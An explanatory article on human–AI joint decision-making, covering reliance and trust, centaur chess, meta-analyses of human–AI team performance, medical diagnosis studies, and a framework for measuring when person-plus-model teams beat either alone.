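# People and AI models deciding together: explanations, division of work, and trust

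## What it means for a person and a model to decide together

In human–AI decision-making, a computer model gives advice on a case and a person makes the decision. A radiologist reads a scan alongside a detection program's output, a loan officer sees a credit score before approving a loan, and a programmer accepts or refuses a change that a language model proposes. A model here is any program that turns the facts of a case into a prediction or recommendation, from a formula with five weights to a system that writes paragraphs. Psychologists, engineers and doctors have all studied these arrangements. People who build them mostly want to know whether the person and model together decide better than either would alone, and what to change if they don't.

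### The parts of a joint decision

For example, a radiologist checks a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for signs of cancer and thinks it is probably clear. The model labels it "suspicious" with 80% confidence and provides a heat map, a colour overlay on the regions that supposedly influenced its output most. She looks again at the area marked in red and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

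The scan is the case, her opinion before she saw any output is her first judgement, the label with its confidence is the advice, the heat map is the explanation, and the recall (or the lack of one) is the final decision. An explanation is anything that appears with a model's output and is meant to tell the user why the model gave it. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output. A heat map can look convincing and still misreport what produced the label. The confidence figure can also mislead. A model has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 scans that receive a figure of 80% should turn out to show cancer.

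The hospital can choose when the radiologist sees the model's advice. If it shows the advice immediately, she may never form a first judgement of her own. It can instead hold the advice back until she has recorded her opinion. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before seeing or accepting advice. Weeks later, the hospital can tell her what the biopsy found, which is called outcome feedback. It could also let the model clear the easiest scans and pass her the rest, which is called deferral. For the scans that reach her, she is a human in the loop, meaning she can approve, change or reject the model's output before it takes effect.

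Trust is a person's attitude towards the model, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. A radiologist with forty scans left at the end of a shift may follow a label she doubts. Another may trust the model but overrule it because she remembers that this patient has a surgical scar where the red patch is. Questionnaires measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of decisions. A hospital that surveys its staff and finds that they trust the model has therefore learned little about whether they follow its advice when they should.

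Over-reliance is following a model's advice when it is wrong, often because of automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, often because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more accurate than the person. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. If a model is right on 88% of scans, a radiologist could follow it on 88% of scans and still rely on it badly, because the scans on which she overrules it could be ones it got right.

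Augmentation means that a person and a model together do better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that they do better than both the person alone and the model alone. Suppose that a radiologist alone judges 80 of 100 scans correctly, a model alone judges 88 correctly, and the two together judge 84 correctly. This is augmentation but not synergy, which would require more than 88. Whether 84 counts as a success depends on what the hospital could otherwise do. The hospital gains four correct readings if it may not let a model read scans unsupervised, but loses four if it may. The distinction comes up constantly because teams in experiments often fail to beat their better member.

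Now suppose that both are right on 72 scans, only the radiologist on 8, only the model on 16, and neither on 4. The question has a yes-or-no answer, so one of them is right whenever they disagree, and nearly all the possible improvement is in the 24 scans where they do. A radiologist who always followed the model would score 88, while one who chose the correct answer in every disagreement would score 96.

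### The centaur in chess

Much of the hope for synergy comes from chess, as does the word "centaur" for a team of person and machine that produces one joint decision. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he named Advanced Chess, in which each player used a PC running chess software. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The match did not test synergy, because no engine played on its own, but it suggests that a shared tool can close the gap between a stronger and a weaker expert.

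Organisers soon loosened the rules. In August 2004 Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer ran a first "freestyle" event, in which entrants could use any engine and consult anyone they liked. That September, according to his annotated game *Nickel - Hydra*, the Berlin correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel began a match against Hydra, a machine with purpose-built chess hardware and backers in Abu Dhabi. Correspondence players have days for each move, and Nickel had other programs to consult. He won 2–0 in six months, and in 2005 he told Lutzenberger, in *Adams can beat Hydra!*, that the British grandmaster Michael Adams could also beat the machine. Adams, then seventh in the world, played a newer version in London that June, without a computer and against the clock, and scored half a point in six games. The newer version also drew a third game with Nickel.

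Nickel's record against engines was mixed, although those results are often presented as a victory for the centaur. In another correspondence match of the period, he faced six anonymous engines and trailed them by 1.5 to 3.5 with one game left, as he wrote in *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives").

The most famous result came from a freestyle tournament on the Playchess server in June 2005. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers. They beat teams of strong grandmasters and won $10,000. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) put their US ratings at 1685 and 1398, which is club level, while grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or higher. The players' own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, gave the second rating as 1381.

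Kasparov credited the winners' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He wrote that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. This is probably the most influential claim about human–machine teams, and it rests on one tournament. Kasparov inferred from the win that the process was better, but nobody varied the process while keeping the players and machines the same.

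The claim about strong computers playing alone is shakier still. Kasparov called Hydra no match for a strong player with a weak laptop, and both Hydra machines that entered did go out before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. But one of them was itself a centaur, because people intervened in its play. It scored 4 points out of 8, only half a point more than the unaided machine, and mistakes by the handlers contributed to the poor showing, as did faults in the program.

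Results soon became less favorable to the person. A team running Hydra won the second tournament in the series, in April 2006. The programmer Vasik Rajlich came second, playing with his own engine, Rybka. Rybka playing unassisted came third in a field with more than thirty titled players, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In a large freestyle event of 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied centaur chess as a model of competition between firms. They found that engines had substituted for traditional chess skill, while skill at working with engines had come to matter. This fits Kasparov's point about process, but leaves open whether a person with that skill, working with an engine, still beats an engine playing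 alone.

One would expect a person's contribution to survive longest in correspondence chess, because players have so much time to think. The international federation allows engines, and for years the best players could still improve on the engines' choices. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) described how he used to win. In one game, a standard opening book gave only one move for White, castling, and the engines of the day also ranked it first because it left White a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a draw, because Black could block the dark squares permanently. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which White could win, though the win was further ahead than the engines could search. In a 2017 game he prepared a surprise on move 12 that was, in his words, "human inspired and computer confirmed".

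Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, and he wrote the article largely to say that this kind of chess was nearly over. Engines built on neural networks had arrived in the previous two years, and he thought the main hope left for humans might be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried that in the final against Sergey Osipov, but he needed 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next step in his plan would have run past the fifty-move limit for a draw, and the game was drawn.

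The results support his claim. Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws. The blog 200 Open Games (2023) counted three real wins, two of them from one-move blunders, after excluding the losses of a player who withdrew and a resignation in a level position. Edwards attributed one of his wins to a clerical error. In the next final, 126 games were draws and the other ten were wins by default after the death of one of the players, the former champion A. S. Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten men now share the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Organisers have begun to look for other ways to separate the players. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments and announced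 a trial of a scoring system that grades them.

A draw between two centaurs doesn't directly compare a centaur with an engine, so it could hide a small human edge. A former highly ranked player argued for such an edge in the online discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, saying that a person can find mistakes in published opening books, steer opponents into them, and weigh several engines against each other. Edwards won by much the same methods, but he wrote about them in the past tense. Settling the question would take long matches between centaurs and unattended engines. In the 32nd final, the most visible effect of human involvement was an occasional mistake, and on present evidence a person adds little or nothing to the best engines.

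### Broken legs and ignored alarms

Chess may be a hard test for the person, because both sides see the whole board and the player has no fact that the engine lacks. A radiologist may well have one, such as the scar in the example above. The psychologist Paul Meehl considered this situation in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas on outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. In nearly all of the twenty or so studies he found, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. He also described the kind of case in which the clinician should do better. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you know that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it, yet anyone can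 see that he will probably stay at home. Meehl thought such cases were real but uncommon, and he doubted that clinicians would overrule a formula only in those cases.

Engineers met a similar problem in cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, separated misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it, for instance by switching off an alarm that has given too many false warnings. A standard example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its officers had followed an automatic steering system for more than a day without noticing that it had lost its satellite signal. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, drew the distinction between trust and reliance that most later work uses. They treated trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach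 their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and people's confidence in their own ability. Lee and See wanted trust to match what the automation can do, and to change as its ability changes from one situation to the next.

Recognizing when the system is wrong is much harder with a predictive model than with an autopilot. An autopilot that has lost its signal is faulty, and a good warning light can alert the pilot. A model that misreads one mammogram in eight is working normally when it does so, and the scans it misreads may not look unusual.

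### What explanations were supposed to do

Explanations were meant to help with cases like the 24 scans on which the radiologist and the model disagree. If all she knows is that the model is right more often than she is, her best policy is to accept its label every time, and the team scores 88. To do better, she needs information that helps her tell when the model is right and when it is wrong. The model's confidence can help, but an explanation could help more because she can check it against what she knows. If the red patch on the heat map sits on the old scar, she has found a broken-leg case and can reject the label. If it sits on a cluster of tiny calcium specks that she passed over, she can change her mind. Lee and See had already advised designers to show operators how the automation reaches its results, in a form they can understand. Heat maps are one way to do this; other displays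 list the inputs that counted most, show similar past cases or give reasons in sentences.

The argument holds only if several things are true. The explanation has to be faithful, or the radiologist is checking reasons that had no bearing on the label. Wrong advice has to come with visibly worse reasons than right advice, which is not guaranteed, because a heat map can highlight the right spot while the label is wrong. She also has to know enough to notice the difference, and she has to look, even on a busy day. If the argument is right, people who get an explanation should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often than people who get the advice alone. If they follow both more often, the explanation has made them more compliant but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

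## Whether to combine person and model at all

Someone who plans to give a radiologist a model usually compares her results with and without it, and goes ahead if they improve. A fuller test scores the person alone, the model alone, and the team, meaning the person with the model's advice. The team's score should be compared with the better of the other two, which was the model's 88 in the earlier example of 100 scans.

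Researchers have to score the person alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same cases, because a radiologist who reads only the scans that a model found difficult will look worse than she is. Medical researchers often have the same clinicians read each case with and without the model, leaving time between the two readings for the clinicians to forget the first.

Without the model's own score, nobody can tell whether the person is improving the model's decisions or making them worse. Anyone who has the cases and the model can get that score with little extra work. Some researchers still see little use in it. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, the relevant question for a clinic is whether physicians with AI do better than physicians alone, because regulators expect human oversight anyway. That is a good reason to care about augmentation, but it doesn't justify leaving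 out the model's score.

### What 106 experiments found

The main evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported scores for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because an experiment with several interfaces or performance measures has more than one.

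The experiments measured different things, including accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common unit called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores vary, and J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. With 20 people in each of two groups, J is 0.98, so the correction is small. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points.

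Teams did clearly better than the person alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did worse than the better of the person and the model working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy. On the 10-point scale, teams scored about 6 points higher than the person alone and about 2 points lower than the better member.

Results vary widely around the average. Vaccaro and colleagues had 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, and in 140 of them (44%) the team did better than either the person or the model alone. Sampling error explains almost none of the spread between experiments, so the situations in which teams win must differ in real ways from those in which they lose.

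Team performance differed most clearly by whether the person or the model did better alone. In the 121 effect sizes where the person was stronger, teams beat both members (g = +0.46). In the 249 where the model was stronger, teams did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a model with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, below the model's 73%. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%.

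Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. A person who scores 55% on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance. If she overrules the model at random, she rejects a right answer 73% of the time, and overruling it on only 9% of the reviews would lower the team's accuracy from 73% to 69%. In the bird task, people could recognise some of the model's mistakes.

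This explanation is plausible but unproven. Experimenters did not assign people to be stronger or weaker than the model, so the comparison is between different tasks, and other differences between those tasks could produce part of the pattern. Results also varied with the kind of data. Teams did much worse than the better of the person or the model alone on numerical data (g = −1.08) and about as well on images (g = 0.07).

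Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants choose from a set of options or give a number, teams did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (g = +0.19). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a model can do while the person supplies the idea. MIT Sloan (2024) presented creative work as the promising area when it announced the study. But the creation result is based on 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence that teams outperform their better member in creative work.

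### How far the result carries

One objection is that the search ended in June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly involve systems that sort cases into categories. Synergy also appeared to improve over time, from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, about zero in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023.

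*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later update from the same group, does not support the hint. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Across the 171 that also included a score for the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The first study covered mostly traditional AI, so the pattern has held despite a change in the technology. Fewer than one in ten of the newer effect sizes include the AI-alone score needed to judge whether to combine person and model at all.

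In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, the person saw the model's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave person and model separate parts of the work, so the study provides little evidence about dividing work this way. Most experiments also gave participants no chance to learn from results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in the experiments that gave them that chance.

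Vaccaro and colleagues excluded tasks that a person or a model can't do alone, where a team may be most useful. They found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the true figure for augmentation is probably below 0.64. They found no such signs for synergy. Most experiments measured plain accuracy, which counts a missed tumour and a needless follow-up equally.

### The evidence from medicine

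*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and also found that medical AI improved clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely beat both the clinician and the model. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta puts the improvement at seven percentage points over clinicians alone and writes that fewer than half of the teams beat both members.

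Liu and colleagues also compared simultaneous use, in which clinicians see the case and the model's output together, with sequential use, in which they make an initial judgement before seeing the output. Simultaneous use brought larger gains, possibly because clinicians who have already made a judgement are slower to change their minds and so follow the model less often. If the model is stronger than the clinician, following it more often will raise her average accuracy, even if she also follows it more often when it is wrong. If average accuracy is the goal, the result is therefore a reason to show a strong model's output immediately rather than hold it back, as in the cognitive forcing described earlier. It doesn't show that clinicians got better at catching the model's errors.

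Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. This fits the 2024 study, where augmentation was 0.74 when the model was stronger than the person and 0.40 when the person was stronger. People with more room to improve gain more from a good model, but their own judgement also adds the least to it.

The wider medical literature looks more encouraging, but many of its studies did not test whether the model helped the clinician. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and 121 of them (86%) reported positive findings. They warn against treating this as an estimate of how well the teams work. "Positive" could mean faster work or satisfied users, and 54 of the 140 studies did not compare clinicians with and without the model. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 made that comparison, and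 only 36 of those also scored the model alone, so at most 36 could show whether the clinician improved on the model. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment and planning measured clinical outcomes.

### When the model alone beats the physician

For years it was safe to ignore how well a model did alone in most of medicine, because no hospital would have let one diagnose patients by itself. Recent results have made that harder. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies published from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model did better than physicians on clinical reasoning. Three of them also tested physicians who had the model's help.

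Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. In a second trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients in five cases. McDuff and colleagues (2025) had 20 internists list up to ten possible diagnoses for each of 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with or without a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had extra training. The table shows their results alongside those for hotel reviews and birds, with all scores as percentages.

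| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Team | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 |
| Diagnosis (Goh, 2024) | 74 | 92 | 76 | −16 |
| Management (Goh, 2025) | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | −0.7 |
| Lists of diagnoses (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4 | 59.1 | 51.7 | −7.4 |

All three medical teams did better than physicians alone and worse than the model, but the size of the loss varied a lot. On diagnosis, physicians gained 2 of the 18 points that they could have had by copying the model. On management they gained nearly all of the available 8 points, and on the lists of diagnoses about half. Lack of practice may explain some of the loss, since many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced language model, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026)

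Models also outperformed physicians on cases closer to practice. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) asked for second opinions on 76 real emergency cases at triage, when little is known about the patient. OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Ferber and colleagues (2026) built a system that works through simulated electronic health records, and it diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

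In October 2026 Microsoft published results for its Diagnostic Orchestrator, which starts from the patient's first complaint and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported that it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could use reference works. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The gap on the published cases somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

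Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that language models already match or outperform physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow because models are improving while physicians who rely on them may lose skill. Applying the results of Vaccaro and Liu, they reason that a model that is consistently better than a person is also better than the two together, so a physician who reviews the model's work is likely to introduce more errors than she corrects. They think AI could be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

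They attribute the harm mostly to algorithm aversion. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

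The essay is most open to challenge in its step from "the model is better" to "the physician makes it worse." The −0.54 in the 2024 study is an average over experiments in which a person saw advice and then decided. It is good evidence against adding a physician in that way to a model that outperforms her, but not against every possible role for her. The management trial also shows that the loss can be close to zero even in the usual arrangement.

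### The case for keeping the physician

Critics of the essay have mostly attacked the tests, which nearly all use written cases or simulated patients, where someone has already selected the relevant facts. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji adds that medicine has often improved what it measures without improving patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where decision support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. Because the trial tested clinicians using AI, it casts as much doubt on the benefits of a team as on those of a model working alone.

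Gupta rightly objects that a correct diagnosis doesn't settle questions of value, such as whether a patient can afford, tolerate or want a treatment. This is probably the best long-term reason to keep a physician, but it supports giving her a different job from the one the essay criticises. She can discuss the options with the patient without also checking diagnoses that the model gets right more often than she does.

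Responsibility raises a similar problem. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. Strong and colleagues found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician, but they also found a mismatch between responsibility and control, because a system's design can steer a decision the clinician will answer for. Patients need someone to answer for a mistake, but that doesn't mean this person should review every case, and a clinician who can't tell the model's good advice from its bad advice gives patients little protection.

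Rare failures are the strongest reason for caution. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. In the worst result, the model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Safety was only moderately related to scores on existing medical benchmarks, so a model can do well on an examination and still give dangerous advice. Even a trial of 300 cases with no severe errors can't rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 cases. Trials with five or six cases provide almost no evidence about severe errors.

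Vaccaro and colleagues accept this point. They write that even if the model is more accurate on average, people may be worth including if they reduce rare and very serious errors. The medical trials above report average scores, so they don't show whether physicians do this. A tired physician who approves almost everything would miss the rare errors along with the common ones.

### A rule for choosing

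The comparison of the three scores should therefore weight each error by the harm it does. Suppose that on 1,000 cases a model alone makes 120 errors, 10 of them severe, while the team makes 160, 4 of them severe. The model is more accurate, at 88% against 84%. But if a severe error is as bad as k ordinary ones, the model's errors are equivalent to 110 + 10k ordinary errors and the team's to 156 + 4k, so the team is the better choice once k is more than about 8. A hospital that considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless recall should keep the radiologist. For sorting letters, the model alone is probably the better choice.

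The person and the model should decide together if the team has the lowest cost. If the person alone does, the person should decide without the model, however good the model's results were elsewhere. If the model alone does, it should decide alone, provided that the law permits it, the test was large enough to reveal severe errors, and someone is answerable for the results and checks a sample of them. Where the law requires a person to decide, that person should work with the model if the team beats the person alone. Any shortfall against the model alone is then a result of the legal requirement.

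If the team and the model alone perform too similarly to tell which is better, the organisation should consider the person's time. This includes time spent checking outputs and dealing with false alarms, which Strong and colleagues found that measures of efficiency often miss. The better choice may also differ between junior and senior staff, or between easy and difficult cases, so an organisation with enough data should compare the team and the model separately for each group. It should repeat the comparison when the model changes, because a person who was stronger than the model last year may not be now.

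## Working out whether the team can win

The three scores show a hospital whether its team beat both members, but not what to change if it didn't. To find that out, the hospital has to look at each case. In the earlier example, the team judged 84 of 100 scans correctly. The radiologist and the model were both right on 72 scans and disagreed on 24. Suppose the radiologist kept her answer on 6 of the 8 scans that only she judged correctly, and switched to the model's answer on the other 2. Suppose she also took the model's advice on 6 of the 16 scans that only it judged correctly, and rejected it on the other 10. She then settled 12 disagreements correctly, which, added to the 72 scans that both got right, makes 84.

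### Eight patterns and two rates

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) write each case as three digits, which show whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 011 means that the person was wrong at first, the advice was right, and the person took it. The table counts the eight patterns for the 100 scans and for two medical studies that they analysed.

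| Pattern | What happened | 100 scans | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Everything wrong | 4 | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Person and advice wrong, final decision right | 0 | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person rejected right advice | 10 | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person adopted right advice | 6 | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person adopted wrong advice | 2 | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rejected wrong advice | 6 | 202 | 954 |
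| 110 | Person and advice right, final decision wrong | 0 | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Everything right | 72 | 947 | 6,464 |

Patterns 001 and 110 look odd because, on a yes-or-no question, they mean that the person dropped an answer the model had just confirmed. People occasionally do this when they reconsider a case.

Researchers can count the patterns only if they record the person's first judgement before the advice appears. The digits are safer than the names, because researchers name the patterns in conflicting ways. The pattern 011 is "correct AI reliance" in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) but "beneficial over-reliance" for Campagner and colleagues, although over-reliance usually means a mistake. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions, and these followed three different schemes.

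Two rates summarise how a person handles disagreements, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

relative AI reliance = 011 / (011 + 010)

relative self-reliance = 101 / (101 + 100)

Relative AI reliance is how often a person whose first answer was wrong switches to the model's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often a person whose first answer was correct keeps it when the model's advice is wrong. The radiologist switched to the model's correct answer on 6 of 16 scans (38%) and kept her own correct answer on 6 of 8 (75%). Both rates leave out the cases on which she and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on advice that matched her own opinion. A hospital needs both rates, since someone who switches to the model's answer at every disagreement scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

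### The conditions for synergy

Suppose that whenever the person and model agree, the final decision follows them, so that 001 and 110 never occur. The team then differs from the model only on cases where the person overrules it. Each 101 is a case that the team gets right and the model alone would have got wrong, and each 010 is the reverse. The team therefore beats the model exactly when 101 is more common than 010. By the same reasoning, the team differs from the person only where the person switches to the model's answer, so it beats the person exactly when 011 is more common than 100. Campagner and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, synergy holds if and only if both conditions do:

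Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Across the 100 scans, the team correctly followed the model over the radiologist in 6 cases (011) and wrongly did so in 2 (100), so it did better than the radiologist alone. But it correctly followed the radiologist over the model in 6 cases (101) and wrongly did so in 10 (010), so it did worse than the model alone.

If the model is more accurate than the person, it is enough to check that 101 exceeds 010, because a team that beats the better member also beats the weaker one. If the person is more accurate, it is enough to check that 011 exceeds 100.

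The conditions also show how good the two rates have to be. Let A be the number of cases that only the model gets right and B the number that only the person gets right. If the person adopts right advice at rate a and keeps right answers at rate s, then:

team − model = sB − (1 − a)A

team − person = aA − (1 − s)B

In the example, A is 16 and B is 8. Even if the radiologist never gave up a right answer (s = 1), she would have to adopt more than half of the right advice to beat the model. If A were 80 and B still 8, she would have to adopt more than 90% of it. The required rates therefore depend on how the errors are distributed, so a rate that is high enough for one team can be too low for another.

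This is why appropriate reliance, in Campagner and colleagues' loose sense, doesn't guarantee synergy. They require only that the person adopts right advice and rejects wrong advice, each more than half the time. Suppose A is 300, B is 100, and both rates are 60%. The person gains 60 cases by overruling the model when it's wrong and loses 120 by overruling it when it's right, so the team does worse than the model.

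The two conditions change if people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the model. The margins 101 minus 010 and 011 minus 100 must then each exceed 110 minus 001, the net number of cases spoiled by abandoning a shared answer.

### Two studies from the counts

In the knee MRI study, radiologists classified knee lesions with advice from a simulated AI system. They recorded an answer, saw the advice, and then made a final decision. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the model 80%, and the team 77%. The radiologists kept right answers in 202 of 223 cases (91%) but adopted right advice in only 46 of 284 (16%).

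The readers disagreed with the model in 507 cases and settled 248 of them (49%) correctly. Always following the model would have settled 56% correctly. The team fails the condition for beating the model, because 202 is smaller than 238, but meets the condition for beating the readers alone, because 46 is larger than 21.

If the readers had settled every disagreement correctly, and kept every answer on which they and the model agreed, the team would have scored about 95%. Nobody could reach that without knowing the answers in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, which is the score from making the best use of the information in the person's own prediction and the model's. For these readers that would be between 80% and 95%, depending on how well their confidence and the model's predicted who was right. They could have beaten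 the model with a modest change, though, by adopting its correct advice in 93 cases instead of 46, with everything else the same.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in video clips with a real AI tool. They scored 77% alone, the tool scored 73%, and the team scored 80%. When they disagreed with the tool, the endoscopists adopted its advice in 827 of the 1,078 cases where it was right (77%) and kept their own answer in 954 of the 1,494 cases where they were right (64%). They gave up right answers far more readily than the radiologists did, but still achieved synergy because they also took most of the good advice. They settled 69% of disagreements correctly, compared with the 58% they would have settled by always trusting themselves. About a fifth of their gain over working alone came from changing answers on which they had agreed with the tool (245 changes corrected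 an answer and 173 spoiled one). A second look might have produced that part of the gain without any advice.

Some datasets are unexpectedly large. Twelve radiologists judging 120 knees should produce 1,440 decisions, but the dataset has 1,548. In a study of spinal X-rays, seven orthopaedists judging 12 images should produce 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288. Perhaps some readers judged the same cases more than once, under different conditions. The percentages do match the counts.

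### The "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and 101 was less common than 010. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model weakens people's efforts to correct it. To avoid it, they recommend slowing users down, for example by asking for their judgement before they see the advice.

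The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. The last two columns show the share of disagreements the team settled correctly, and the share it would have settled correctly by always siding with the better member.

| Study | Person | Model | Team | Right advice adopted | Right answers kept | Disagreements settled correctly | By siding with better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
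| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 | 49 | 56 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 | 55 | 68 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 | 52 | 68 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 | 56 | 57 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 | 58 | 55 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 | 69 | 58 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 | 86 | 52 |

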